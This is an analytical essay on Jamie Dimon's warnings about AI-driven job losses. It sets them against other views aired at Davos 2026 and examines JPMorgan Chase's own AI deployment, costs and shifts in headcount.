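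Dimon wanted different responses to the threat of cyberattacks and the loss of jobs. He argued for controlling access to the most powerful models to guard against cyberattacks. On jobs, he wanted employers to keep adopting AI, with help for displaced workers and slower layoffs in an extreme case. His remark about ballistic missiles is not evidence that he had grown more worried about employment.

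### Did he change his mind?

The case that Dimon retreated from his warning rests mainly on tone. In October 2025 he said "You'll have a revolution", and nine months later he wanted people to stop being breathless. In between, he plainly predicted unrest in January, raised it as a muddled moral question in February, and did not mention it when he discussed AI in April. He also had a motive to retreat, because the press had presented his Davos remarks as support for a ban on layoffs and he had denied this to investors.

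Dimon repeatedly paired reassurance with warning. In October 2025, he predicted a revolution and moments later urged companies to deploy AI. In the April letter, the point about AI creating many jobs comes directly before the point about workers failing to keep up. His advice not to be breathless also fits his February statement that he was preparing for a problem without predicting one. The questions also affected his answers. Minton Beddoes had asked him about a "cataclysmic" effect on the labour market, which invites a different answer from a question about the bank's results.

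The second reading fits the period from October 2025 better. Dimon did not withdraw his claim that very fast job losses would do serious harm, or his advice to prepare for them, in any of these later statements. His position changed most clearly between April 2024 and October 2025, when he went from saying AI "may reduce certain job categories" to saying it "will eliminate jobs", and from treating this as a staffing question for one bank to treating it as a problem for government and society.

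But Dimon's warning was conditional, and he never said how likely he thought it was that AI would go too fast. He could have halved his private estimate between January and July without contradicting himself. The July remark is some evidence that he had lowered it, though he may only have thought that other people's fears had grown greater than his own.

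## What others at Davos 2026 said about AI and jobs

When Zanny Minton Beddoes asked Dimon whether half of all entry-level office jobs could be gone within five years, she was asking about a forecast by Dario Amodei. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Minton Beddoes also chaired a discussion that week between Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Other speakers at Davos, almost all of whom had something to sell or members to represent, had different views. Some thought the fears about jobs were exaggerated, while others cared less about the number of jobs than about who would profit from AI and control its use.

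### How many jobs, and how soon

Amodei started his argument with software, saying that some of Anthropic's engineers no longer write code but let the model write it and then edit the result. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he added, "I think, I don't know, we might be six to 12 months away" from the model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end". That would be between July 2026 and January 2027.

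Fortune's editor-in-chief reported a much stronger version of Amodei's forecast. In *CEOs at Davos were split on how bad the AI job wipeout will be*, Shontell (2026) wrote that he had noted that software engineers "are six to 12 months from being obsolete". This wording drops all his hedges and shifts the claim from the work to the workers. His own forecast was still bold, since "end to end" covers more than typing code. But an engineer whose model does the programming may still have a job deciding what to build and checking that it works.

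Amodei stood by his earlier forecast for office jobs. He said he had made it six months before Davos, so its "one to five years" would end around the middle of 2030. He said AI was not affecting the labour market then, but that he might now be seeing the beginnings of an effect in software. He could imagine Anthropic needing fewer people, first at the junior level and then at the middle level.

Amodei also thought AI might be better than humans at everything within one or two years, or a little longer. He explained that only half of the entry-level jobs would go, over as long as five years, because employers take time to replace people and workers adapt. About 80% of people once farmed, he said, and when machines took over farming they moved into factories and later into offices. But he worried that AI's abilities are growing exponentially and will "overwhelm our ability to adapt". This is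 very close to Dimon's argument, except that Amodei gave a date. Dimon called the same outcome possible but would not endorse the number.

Hassabis expected the next five years to be milder. He put the chance of AI having all of a human's cognitive abilities by the end of the decade at 50%. He argued that AI can improve quickly at coding and mathematics because the answers are easy to verify, whereas a chemist may have to test a new compound in a laboratory. Until human-level AI arrives, he expected some jobs to suffer and better ones to appear, as usually happens with a new technology. For 2026 he predicted "the beginnings of maybe impacting" junior jobs and internships, and he thought hiring might slow at his own company, though The Decoder's *Deepmind and Anthropic CEOs expect AI to hit entry-level jobs and internships* reports that he was "already noticing" the effect there.

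Hassabis advised students to become extremely good with AI tools, which he said are nearly free. He thought this might do more for them than an internship. It may help the first students who try it, but because the tools are nearly free, every applicant can pick up the skill, and it gives none of them much of an advantage. An internship also gets a student inside a company.

Amodei suspected that he and Hassabis disagreed only about timing, and that the timing depended on how soon AI could do the work of improving AI. Both men sell the technology they were describing. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's revenue grew from $1 billion to $10 billion in 2025, and Minton Beddoes mentioned that the company was raising more money. Saying that AI will soon do an engineer's work helps Anthropic with investors, but it also invites the kind of public backlash that Hassabis called a definite risk, so self-interest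 doesn't fully explain why Amodei keeps saying it.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, spoke on the same day as Dimon and described a shortage of workers. His first reason was the construction of the power plants, chip factories and data centres that AI needs. He called this the largest infrastructure build-out in human history, with a few hundred billion dollars spent and trillions still to come. In the transcript published with Digital Watch's *Conversation with Jensen Huang, President and CEO of NVIDIA* (2026), he mentions 20 new chip plants from TSMC and 30 computer plants from three other companies. According to W.Media's *AI has led to largest infrastructure buildout in human history*, he said that the people who build such factories could earn six-figure salaries and that "we have a great shortage in that".

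Even if Huang is right, his argument has little bearing on Amodei's forecast, which was about office jobs. Much of the building work will also end when the factories and data centres are finished. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Plumbers in Demand as AI Upends Job Market* (2026) reported that Huang "brushed off longer term concerns" and based his case on current demand.

Huang's second, more general reason was that a job's purpose is different from the tasks in it, according to NVIDIA's account of the session, *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*. He joked that anyone watching him on an ordinary day would think he was a typist. A radiologist's purpose is to diagnose disease and help patients, and studying scans is one of the tasks. He said AI now does that task very fast, so radiologists see more patients, hospitals earn more, and the number of radiologists has gone up. He gave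 a similar example about nurses, who spend nearly half their time on charts and notes.

Radiologists are a fair example of an effect economists recognise, but it depends on demand. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), explains that employment in an occupation can grow when technology makes it more productive, provided that lower prices lead customers to buy much more of the service. It suggests law as a possible case. Where customers don't want much more, the same output needs fewer people, as happened in farming and manufacturing. Hospitals have patients waiting, but a bank doesn't need more account reconciliations because they have become cheaper. Dimon said in October 2025 that a headcount in that kind of work could suddenly fall by 40%. Huang's argument is therefore good for some occupations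 and poor for others, which seem to include clerical work. He also has a commercial interest in AI, since he sells the chips used in the data centres.

In Shontell's paraphrase, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the Trump administration's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, thought the worry about jobs was "way overblown" compared with the current job numbers. Sacks feared that American pessimism would cost the country its race with China, where people are more optimistic about AI. Amodei had already conceded the point about current numbers, since his forecast was about what would happen later. The point about China, if correct, is a reason not to spread alarm, but it isn't evidence that the alarm is false. Dimon could have agreed with much of Sacks's view. He also said that other countries would use AI whatever the United States did, and he declined to forecast mass job losses.

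Shontell heard a wide range of views from executives in private. One at a large technology company thought AI would replace almost every job, one after another. The head of an AI start-up expected more jobs and more billionaires. The chief executive of an Asian technology company expected a V-shaped curve, with jobs falling steeply over the next few years and then rising steeply. This last view fits Dimon's warning best, because people who lose their jobs during the fall would have to get by until jobs return.

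The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), published that month, sets out four scenarios for 2030, based on whether AI advances exponentially or gradually and how many workers have the skills to use it. In "The Age of Displacement", AI advances fast and workers are unprepared. Companies automate faster than people can retrain, unemployment jumps and governments face instability. Dimon warned of roughly this scenario. Even when workers are well prepared for fast progress, many occupations disappear and displacement is common, so training reduces the harm but doesn't eliminate it.

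The scenarios come from discussions with corporate strategists and other experts, and the Forum attached no probabilities to them. In the paper's survey of more than 10,000 executives, 54% expected AI to displace many existing jobs and 24% expected it to create many new ones. The executives answered in 2024, before most companies had tried AI agents, but their answers were less optimistic than the public statements at Davos in January 2026.

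### Who gains

In the same survey, about 45% of the executives thought AI would raise profit margins, and 12% thought it would lead to higher wages.

Larry Fink opened the meeting on 20 January with a warning about who benefits from AI. Fink runs BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, and had been interim co-chair of the Forum since August 2025. *BlackRock’s billionaire CEO warns AI could be capitalism’s next big failure* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports him saying that wealth created since the fall of the Berlin Wall had gone to too narrow a share of people in rich countries, and that the early gains from AI were going to the owners of models, data and infrastructure. He then asked what would happen to everyone else if AI did to white-collar workers "what globalization did to blue-collar workers".

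Fink slightly softened his comparison of AI to globalisation on stage. In his prepared text, quoted in Axios' *BlackRock chief Larry Fink warns Davos*, AI "threatens to replay the same pattern", but on stage he called its effect on white-collar workers an "open question". The comparison is about more than the number of jobs. Globalisation made many countries richer on average while some towns lost their main employer, and a similar result from AI would be compatible with everything Huang said about growth.

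Fink wanted "a credible plan for broad participation", meaning one that would make more people owners of growth. The next day he told Huang that AI would be a great investment for pension funds and that the average saver should have a part in it. (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang on how AI is becoming the next great infrastructure build* (Markovitz and Akram, 2026), a Forum article, attributes the remark about savers to Huang, but Nvidia's account and Digital Watch's summary both attribute it to Fink, and it sounds like him.) BlackRock earns its money by managing such savings, so his proposal would bring it business.

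Rogelberg cites Federal Reserve data showing that the poorer half of Americans, about 165 million people, own $628 billion in shares, or roughly $3,800 each. If AI tripled the value of those shares, the one-time gain would replace a few months of a modest salary. Broad ownership could matter a great deal over a generation, but it would do little for somebody who loses a job in 2027. Dimon also drew his lesson from what trade had done to American workers, but he looked to wages and public assistance, which would reach people in time.

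Kristalina Georgieva, the managing director of the IMF, said in a panel on the final Friday that for people new to the workforce AI is "like a tsunami hitting the labor market", according to Fortune. The Free Press Journal's *A Tsunami Is Hitting Labour Market With AI* (2026) shows that she had been using the word for days. She argued that AI removes tasks employers usually give to beginners, which makes it harder for young people to find a good first job. She also said that change was moving fast, that nobody knew how to make it safe or inclusive, and that her biggest worry was leaving deployment to the market.

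Georgieva expected AI to change who does well. In an interview with the World Economic Forum during the meeting, she said that the fear of AI shrinking employment "so far is not proven by data". *AI productivity gains are making the rich richer* (Bove, 2026) reports her explanation that skilled people whose work AI improves earn more and spend more in local restaurants and shops, which creates jobs for people with fewer skills. Those in the middle, whose jobs AI doesn't improve, fall behind. On the same panel, Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, added that AI needs a lot of capital, energy and data, so the benefits may go to those who already control them.

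Georgieva's evidence that AI was not shrinking the number of jobs was weaker than she made it sound. She told the Forum that a 1% increase in new skills leads to 1.3% more employment. The figure comes from Jaumotte and colleagues, who studied online job advertisements and compared local labour markets in the United States. But it covers every skill that was rare or unknown a decade or so ago, including new ones in health care and business. For AI skills alone, the researchers found no gain in total employment. In occupations that AI could largely take over, employment was 3.6% lower in regions with strong demand for AI skills than in other regions, five years after those skills first appeared. In Germany, they found no significant effect on employment even from new skills in general. These are correlations, and Georgieva may still be right about total employment, but the 1.3% figure is not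 evidence for her claim.

The study offers Dimon more support, finding that faster change is more disruptive. An economy can more easily absorb a change spread over a working generation, it argues, because older workers retire and younger ones train for something else. This is the economic case for a phase-in. It also suggests defining "too fast" more specifically than Dimon ever did, as something like faster than people leave and enter the workforce.

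### What the IMF's 60% measures

Georgieva also repeated two figures common in coverage of AI and jobs, that AI will affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% worldwide. Bove writes that AI could "transform or eliminate" that many, but doesn't say how many would be transformed and how many eliminated.

The numbers come from *Gen-AI*, a 2024 paper by IMF staff (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues). They measure the share of workers in occupations with high exposure to AI, where exposure is the overlap between what AI can do and the abilities an occupation requires. High exposure does not mean that the job will disappear, and it can leave a worker better off.

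To separate the two outcomes, the authors added a second measure, complementarity, which reflects how far an occupation's social, ethical and physical setting, and the skill it requires, protect workers from replacement. Judges are highly exposed because AI is good at analysing text, but society is unlikely to let an unsupervised machine make rulings, so AI will probably make judges more productive. Clerical workers are also highly exposed, and few people object to a machine doing the filing. Telemarketers are the paper's main example of workers at risk of replacement.

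| Share of employment | Exposed, AI likely to help | Exposed, AI may replace | Total exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| Emerging market economies | 16% | 24% | 40% |
| Low-income countries | 8% | 18% | 26% |

The closest figure to a count of threatened jobs in rich countries is 33%, but it depends on a relative measure. The paper rates an occupation "high" or "low" according to whether it scores above or below the median. This ranks occupations against each other but doesn't measure how much of any job AI can do, and a different cutoff would have produced a different headline figure. The paper also holds the tasks in each occupation fixed, leaves out how quickly companies adopt AI, and gives no date. Turning either 60% or 33% into a forecast like Amodei's would require assumptions about all of these.

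The paper is also of limited use for assessing the prospects of Dimon's truck drivers, because it does not account for AI combined with robotics. It is more useful for the office workers Minton Beddoes asked him about. In Britain and Brazil, people with degrees have historically moved more easily from the kinds of jobs now at risk into the kinds AI is likely to help. People without degrees moved less, and older workers may struggle to find new work. If this pattern continues, a laid-off analyst has better prospects than a laid-off driver, though the past moves happened in ordinary years, when the analyst was not competing with thousands of others.

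Georgieva told governments that they needed advice, and she has an institutional interest in saying so because the IMF exists partly to advise its 191 member governments. That interest does not obviously favour one answer on jobs. Cazzaniga and colleagues wrote in their own names, with a notice that their views were not necessarily the IMF's.

### Who decides

Union leaders at Davos complained instead that the people arguing about what AI would do to workers were mostly employers. Liz Shuler is the president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation. On 21 January, the day of Dimon's interview, she told a panel that there would "absolutely" be "a revolution" if the people directing AI wanted only to replace workers and leave them on the street with "no path forward". The progressive news site Common Dreams (2026) reported her remarks.

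Dimon had also used the word "revolution" three months earlier, when he said that throwing well-paid people onto the street would bring one. The heads of the largest American bank and the largest American union federation were making the same conditional prediction, but they were worried about different things. In Dimon's example, the speed and size of the job losses would cause trouble even if every employer meant well. Shuler was concerned with what employers are trying to do and whether they leave workers a way forward. She complained that people wake up to find new technology in their jobs "without training, without them having a say".

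In *Social dialogue cannot happen without working people being heard*, an article for the Forum before the meeting, Shuler wrote that AI should bring a revolution in productivity, with rising wages and more time for families. She wasn't against the technology, but she had learned from forty years of American experience that higher productivity doesn't bring those gains automatically, and she blamed weak unions and weak regulators. Dimon has also promised a shorter working week, but he expected it to arrive with the technology, while Shuler thought workers would have to bargain for it.

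Two other union leaders spoke to Reuters, whose report appeared in the newspaper Dawn. Christy Hoffman, general secretary of the 20-million-member UNI Global Union, said that companies were selling AI as a productivity tool, which "often means doing more with fewer workers". Luc Triangle, general secretary of the International Trade Union Confederation, said that anxiety persists despite many executives' promises of new jobs because workers who have little say in how their employer introduces AI will see it as a threat.

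Triangle is probably right that consultation would help, but a lack of it can't fully explain workers' anxiety. A clerk whose company consults her carefully about her own replacement still has good reason to be anxious. And some employers offer reassurance without giving workers any formal say. Bill McDermott, the chief executive of the software company ServiceNow, told Shontell that he had vowed some years earlier not to lay off employees. When AI agents took over work in his IT department, the staff either became managers of the agents or retrained for other jobs in the company. But he can withdraw that promise, which is the unions' point. Unions also have their own interest in a right to consultation, because they would usually be the ones consulted.

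Dimon left the decision to government and business and gave workers no part in it. He had also complained to shareholders in 2025 about unions fighting new technologies. He may not have thought to mention unions in a short interview, but the omission matters in practice because a phase-in is mainly about deciding which jobs go first and how slowly, and unions ordinarily bargain over such decisions.

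### Taxing AI, and slowing it

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told Reuters that AI would make economies more productive and that its problems were all solvable. According to Dawn, he mentioned taxing AI activities as one possible way to help workers, and said politicians needed to become more familiar with the technology. Microsoft would presumably pay a large amount under such a tax, so the idea does not obviously serve Gates's financial interests.

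Dimon wanted retraining, relocation and income support, but he never said at Davos who should pay for them. Gates's idea of a tax on AI would raise money from the companies doing the automating. It would also make replacing a worker a little less profitable, so some employers would wait, and automation would phase in slightly more slowly without any rule about layoffs. Deciding what to tax would be hard because the same software may replace a clerk and help a nurse with her notes. Taxing both uses would discourage the ones that everyone at Davos said they wanted. Gates offered the tax only as an idea, and the report includes no rate or definition. Dimon dislikes sending more money to Washington, so he probably would not have been keen.

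Amodei and Hassabis both said they would prefer AI to develop more slowly. Hassabis thought a slightly slower pace would give society time to get things right, if companies and countries could coordinate. Amodei said he couldn't slow down alone, because rival countries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He proposed that the United States stop selling advanced chips to China, though Huang's company would lose customers as a result. The race would then be between companies like his and Hassabis's, he said, and they could work something out.

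They were talking about the development of AI, whereas Dimon wanted to slow job losses. But he faces a version of Amodei's difficulty, which the World Economic Forum's displacement scenario describes. In it, some governments try to restrict mass deployment, and competition makes the restrictions "economically and politically untenable". The scenario is imagined and proves nothing, but this outcome is what one would expect if Dimon's first premise is true and companies must adopt AI because their rivals will.

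### Whether AI is the real cause

Two executives told Reuters that companies already planning layoffs would use AI as an excuse. Dawn's report does not name the executives or say how they knew. Chief executives have an obvious motive to blame AI, because it makes them look modern and spares them from admitting to overhiring or falling sales, which would look careless.

A survey published at the start of the meeting gives the suspicion some support. PwC (2026), the accounting and consulting firm, asked 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries what AI had done for their companies over the previous 12 months. Thirty per cent reported higher revenue and 26% lower costs, but 22% said their costs had gone up. Only 12% had seen both higher revenue and lower costs, and 56% had seen neither. Fewer than a quarter were using AI to a large extent in any part of the business that PwC asked about.

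If most companies had not yet saved any money with AI, it is hard to believe that AI had already done the work of large numbers of their staff, though the survey doesn't rule it out. A quarter of companies reported lower costs, and a quarter of the world's large employers could dismiss a lot of people. A company can also cut jobs because it expects AI to do the work next year, so AI can cause job losses before it produces savings. The answers are also old by the standards of this subject. PwC's *CEO confidence in revenue outlook hits five-year low* (2026) dates them to between 30 September and 10 November 2025. PwC, which sells advice on putting AI to use, concluded that companies seeing little benefit from it needed better "foundations".

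Some executives at Davos reported large time savings from AI. The chief commercial officer of BNY, a large American bank, said it had cut the research for taking on a new client from two days to ten minutes. Cisco's president said projects that would have taken one person 19 years were taking a couple of weeks. Neither example clearly shows that jobs were lost, and Cisco had thought its projects too tedious to do at all. BlackRock's chief operating officer said the firm wanted to keep its headcount flat while it grew. That eliminates no current jobs, but it does mean fewer openings for the graduates Georgieva was worried about, and layoff figures would not capture that reduction in hiring.

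PwC also asked chief executives which question concerned them most, and 42% chose whether they were changing fast enough to keep up with technology. In financial services, 53% did. Dimon's belief that a bank which ignores AI will lose was evidently common among his competitors, and such a widespread fear can lead banks to deploy AI before the returns are clear, whether or not the fear is justified.

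Dimon himself said in October 2025 that some of the savings people credit to AI come from improving a procedure. This complicates his Davos proposal. If companies call ordinary cuts AI layoffs, slowing the use of AI would save fewer jobs than the announcements suggest. And if a government restrained only layoffs caused by AI, employers would have a strong incentive to attribute them to something else, so a workable rule would probably have to cover all large layoffs.

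## JPMorgan Chase's own use of AI and its effect on staff

JPMorgan Chase employed almost the same number of people at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, but fewer worked in operations and more dealt with clients. In July 2026 Dimon told analysts that AI had eliminated 30% to 40% of the jobs in some parts of the bank, according to The Next Web's *Dimon says AI already eliminated 30 to 40 percent of jobs*. He added that the bank had offered most of those affected another job at the firm.

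### What the bank uses AI for

At Davos, Dimon mentioned about 500 uses of AI at the bank. AI News (2025) had counted more than 450 a month earlier, and by July 2026 the number was almost 1,000, according to The Next Web. The counts are a poor measure of AI's effect on the bank, because a "use case" has no standard size. A model that checks every card payment for fraud could count as one, and so could a tool that takes notes in meetings.

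Much of the bank's AI predates chatbots. Jeremy Barnum, the chief financial officer, told investors in February that machine learning had been improving revenue and costs for many years, particularly in marketing and fraud detection, according to JPMorganChase's *2026 Company Update Transcript* (2026). A fraud model learns from past payments which patterns tend to indicate theft, then scores new payments so that staff can concentrate on the suspicious ones. No bank could check that many payments by hand, so people never did much of this work.

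Generative AI, which writes text and computer code, is the newer part of the bank's AI use and overlaps most with office work. Barnum said the bank was focusing it on customer service, including call centres, and software engineers. Doug Petno, who co-runs the commercial and investment bank, listed other uses there: forecasting clients' cash flow, helping bankers prepare to sell, checking compliance, and pricing loans and deposits.

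Mary Callahan Erdoes, who runs asset and wealth management, gave the most detailed example. Her division studied 200 people working on internal controls, who each had to read more than 50 pages, compare what they found and ask the right questions. The division wrote 80 prompts (standard instructions to a language model) to help with this work. About 3,000 people across the bank have since used the prompts, and she thought another 3,000 to 5,000 could. She said this took the "no-joy-work" out of people's days and freed them for more valuable tasks. She didn't say how much time the prompts saved, or whether the bank would still need 200 people in that group.

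Responsibility for this work is spread across the bank. Erdoes said that the operating committee, the bank's senior management group, includes a dedicated AI specialist as well as the technology chief, Lori Beer. Below it, each business has its own teams looking for uses for AI. Dimon told investors that the bank works on AI both "bottoms-up" and "top-down", and called the results "incremental", according to JPMorganChase. His language was more modest than at Davos, where he talked about electricity and the internet.

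### LLM Suite and AI agents

The internal language-model system that Dimon mentioned at Davos is called LLM Suite. The bank released it in summer 2024 to give staff access to large language models in a secure environment, according to JPMorganChase, and people first used it mainly to generate ideas and draft text. The bank owns the platform, but other companies supply the models, as McKinsey's *JPMorgan Chase’s Derek Waldron on building an AI-first bank culture* explains. A consultant quoted in American Banker's *How JPMorganChase democratized employee access to gen AI* was therefore not quite right to call it a "proprietary large language model".

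AI companies usually charge for the use of their models by the token, a small chunk of text. In July, Barnum called the bank's token costs trivial but expected them to grow faster in the second half of the year, The Next Web reports. If they become large, the bank will have to compare the cost of using a model with the cost of employing a person more carefully than it does now.

Published figures for the number of users conflict. Dimon gave a figure of 150,000 weekly users at Davos and again in February, which suggests that the 50,000 in Fortune's first report was a mistake. AI News gives 200,000 daily users, and VentureBeat reports that usage reached 250,000 employees within months of the launch. Daily users can't outnumber weekly users, so the larger figures probably count everyone with an account. Quartr's *JPMorganChase (JPM) Investor Day 2025 summary*, for instance, reports that more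 than 200,000 employees had access to such tools.

According to Dimon's figure, just under half of the staff use LLM Suite in a given week. The Next Web repeated the same figure in July. Regular use may have levelled off, or executives may have kept quoting an old round number.

Barnum was more interested in how people use the system. He said they were moving on from brainstorming and summarising to connecting the models to the software they use every day. Agents go further. A language model drafts a reply to a customer and leaves the rest to the employee, whereas an agent could also look up the account, correct the error, send the reply and record what it had done. The bank has recently introduced an agent for its own staff, the Employee Assistant. In her 2026 *Letter to Shareholders*, Jennifer Piepszak, the bank's chief operating officer, writes that it can "take action across the firm".

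A drafting tool saves a person some time, but the bank can only turn that into fewer jobs by reorganising the work so that, say, nine people do what ten did. An agent that handles routine cases from start to finish leaves only the unusual ones, which a much smaller team can handle.

Customers may also have agents, and at the February session an analyst, Steven Chubak, asked whether people would use them to move idle cash to the account paying the most interest. Banks make a lot of money from cash that customers don't bother to move. Marianne Lake, who then ran the consumer bank, replied that people could already move it easily. That may be true, but most people still have to remember to do it, while an agent could do it automatically. Dimon seems to have taken the threat more seriously, since he had said at Davos that agents could lead to the bank "winning and losing in big areas".

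### What it costs and what it saves

JPMorgan Chase expects to spend about $19.8 billion on technology in 2026, 10% more than in 2025, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026), which contains the slides from the February session. That is roughly $62,000 per employee. The budget covers all technology, however, and Barnum attributed the increase to many things besides AI projects, including inflation, cloud computing, higher memory chip prices caused by AI-related shortages, and the work of taking over Apple's credit card.

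Barnum also said the bank had found about $600 million of efficiencies in its technology spending, "some of which are AI-related", but he didn't say how much came from AI. The total is 3% of the technology budget.

Dimon said in February that the bank decides whether many AI projects are worth doing by calculating their net present value, which is the expected future gain minus the cost, in today's money. Some projects bring in revenue, some avoid costs and some reduce fraud and other risks. He said the bank can measure a benefit from part of its generative AI but leaves it out of those calculations "because it's too vague".

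Dimon's example was LLM Suite. Its 150,000 weekly users think it saves them each four hours a week. (Dimon said four hours a *day*, which the bank corrected in its transcript.) That would total 600,000 hours a week, the working time of 15,000 people on a 40-hour week, or nearly 5% of the staff. But Dimon said the bank doesn't see the time saved show up as reduced headcount.

There are a few possible reasons. People may overestimate the time they save, which is easy to do when nobody checks. They may spend the saved time on other work, which would help the bank without cutting jobs. Or the savings may be spread too thinly to eliminate a position, since saving half a day for each of ten people in ten teams does not make any one of them redundant. If so, managers could still cut jobs later when they redesign the teams.

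The bank's total for "AI benefits" is even less useful for judging the effect on jobs. AI News reports that these benefits were growing by 30% to 40% a year, but a growth rate means little without the starting amount. A footnote to the February slides defines the benefits as estimated revenue growth, cost reduction and savings from lower risk that are directly attributable to AI. Revenue is the largest part, and a model that helps sell more credit cards would raise the total without replacing any staff.

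The slides also list six measures of productivity, all of which improved by 4% to 29% in 2025. They include the cost of fraud per $100 of card sales, the cost of a share trade, and the number of transactions that each employee screens in the payments business. Barnum highlighted accounts per operations employee in the consumer bank, which rose by 6%. Only one of the six, coding efficiency, is explicitly a gain from AI. The others would also improve with better procedures, older kinds of software or growth, since accounts per employee, for example, rises when the bank wins customers.

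AI has not yet made the bank cheaper to run. The bank forecast in February that costs would rise by about 9% in 2026, to $105 billion, and by July it had raised that forecast by $2.5 billion, mostly because its trading and investment banking had done better than planned. Asked when AI would slow the growth in costs, Dimon suggested "maybe a slowdown in '27 or '28" but said that AI "still remains to be seen", according to StatementDog's *摩根大通 (JPM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the July call. This was a cautious answer given that he had said at Davos that the technology would not take 20 years to roll out.

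### Fewer people in operations, more with clients

The bank had grown quickly before 2025. It added more than 60,000 employees in five years, according to AIM Research's *JPMorgan Is Betting on AI and Letting Attrition Do the Rest*. At the investor day in May 2025 Barnum announced that the bank was asking its managers to "resist head count growth where possible", as Business Insider reported, and said that AI would help. The total rose by only 0.4% in 2025, and the change was uneven:

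| Type of work | Change in headcount, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Revenue-producing and front-office support | +4% |
| Technology | +1% |
| Support | −2% |
| Operations | −4% |
| All employees | about 0% |

Operations staff process payments and statements, deal with fraud cases and keep accounts in order. StartupTalky's *JPMorgan Chase Eyes Major Job Role Reallocation as AI Transforms Operations* attributes the whole shift to AI. Barnum gave a broader explanation, a policy he called "living within our means". It was supposed to stop managers from hiring as their automatic response to every problem, though it was not a hiring freeze. AI makes such a policy easier to follow, but a bank could shrink its back office this way without AI.

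The slides give only percentages. In July, Dimon said that 150,000 people worked in the bank's operating and call centres, and 4% of that would be 6,000 jobs. The real fall was probably smaller, and a few thousand jobs is a reasonable guess. If operations made up nearly half of the bank, a 4% drop there would have outweighed the growth elsewhere and reduced total headcount.

Surprisingly, the table shows that the technology department grew slightly, even though software engineers are among the heaviest users of AI at the bank. Barnum had also budgeted for more technology staff in 2026 because the businesses wanted more products built. This fits Jensen Huang's argument about radiologists, since the bank has a long list of software it wants.

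Executives have made several slightly different forecasts. Lake predicted at the 2025 investor day that AI would let the bank cut staff in operations and account services by 10%, and said she would bet on a larger reduction, according to Entrepreneur's *JPMorgan Chase Says AI Could Cut Headcount By 10% in Some Divisions*. According to Quartr's summary, the 10% fall would happen over five years, or about 2% a year, while the business grew by 25% or more. The 4% fall in 2025 was twice as fast, although it covers operations across the whole bank and Lake's forecast was for her own division.

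Dimon's forecast for the bank as a whole changed within three months. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan CEO Sees Headcount Steady Despite AI* (2025) reports that in November 2025 he said headcount would probably stay steady or rise if "we do a good job". At Davos in January he guessed that the bank would have fewer employees in five years, though he may have had a shorter period in mind the first time. Piepszak took a position between the two in April, writing that "the goal is not fewer headcount" but that it would probably be the outcome in certain jobs. In May, The Next Web reports, Dimon said the bank would probably hire fewer bankers and more AI specialists, which would slow growth in one of the areas that had been expanding.

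### How a bank can shrink without dismissing anyone

The slides show only the net change in operations staff, a fall of 4%. Dismissals, resignations and retirements that the bank doesn't replace (attrition), and moves to other departments (redeployment) all reduce the number of staff, while hiring increases it. The 4% figure therefore doesn't show how many people the bank laid off.

The Miami Herald's *How many employees does JPMorgan Chase have in 2026* (2026) reports that the bank had announced no major company-wide layoffs in 2026. This doesn't rule out smaller layoffs in single departments. Still, attrition alone could explain most of what happened in 2025.

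The February slides don't include an attrition rate, so suppose that 8% of staff leave of their own accord each year. Take a department of 1,000 people and apply Lake's forecast, a cut of 10% over five years in equal steps:

- About 384 people leave over the five years.
- The bank needs 100 fewer people at the end, so it replaces 284 of those who left.
- It dismisses nobody.

The department shrinks even though the bank still hires more than 50 people a year for it. If only 3% of staff left each year instead of 8%, the bank could still make the same cut without dismissing anyone, but it would hire far fewer people.

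The same method would work for the whole bank. If 8% of employees left each year and the bank replaced half of them, its workforce would fall from 318,512 to about 260,000 in five years. Dimon's guess at Davos could therefore come true on a large scale without layoffs.

Attrition alone would not be enough in the units where AI eliminated 30% to 40% of the jobs. At 8% a year, with no hiring, a unit takes more than four years to lose 30% of its people and about six to lose 40%. In The Next Web's account, Dimon didn't say how long those cuts took, which units they affected or how large the units were. But LLM Suite was only two years old in July 2026, so if generative AI was responsible, the jobs probably disappeared faster than people would have left on their own. In that case, the bank must have moved many of the remaining employees or let them go.

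Attrition also tends to create vacancies where the bank still needs staff, because people quit branches and trading desks as well as back offices. The bank can fill these posts with people whose work AI has taken over, but only if they can do the new job and are willing to go where it is. Redeployment, unlike attrition, therefore depends on retraining.

### The people it does not hire

Nobody loses a job in the example of the 1,000-person department, but about 400 people who would have got a job at the bank don't get one. Lake assumed in the forecast that the business would grow by 25%. With no gain in productivity, the department would have needed 1,250 people at the end of the five years. It would have hired about 690 over that time, to replace those who left and to fill 250 new posts. Instead it hires 284, and its headcount falls by 100.

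That comparison is a little unfair to the bank. Without the productivity gains, it might have charged more, grown less and hired fewer than 690 people. Some of the money saved will also create jobs elsewhere, such as at the more than 160 branches that Barnum said the bank would open in 2026. But the people who would have applied for the back-office posts may not get the branch jobs, and many of them live in other places.

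These losses are also almost invisible. Employees whom the bank dismisses know who did it and can protest, sue or talk to a reporter, while applicants who find no vacancy may put it down to bad luck. A company that wants to avoid anger is therefore much safer leaving posts empty. This is also kinder to existing staff, many of whom have mortgages and years of experience that only JPMorgan Chase values. The burden falls more on people who are starting out, though whether this is happening across the economy is a separate question about entry-level hiring.

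### Is the bank doing what Dimon warns about?

Critics can fault Dimon for telling governments to prepare for mass job losses from AI while his own bank uses it to cut jobs, by as much as 40% in some areas.

Most of the facts in the charge are correct, but Dimon has never hidden them. He began his argument at Davos by saying that companies, including his own, will deploy AI because their competitors will. The history of LLM Suite provides some evidence for this. The consultant in American Banker thought its launch had probably pressured other banks to speed up their own projects. So JPMorgan Chase is one of the causes of the race as well as a participant in it, which Dimon tends not to mention.

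Dimon also warned about sudden mass job losses, not job cuts in general. The bank as a whole has had no such losses. Its headcount was flat, and client-facing work grew.

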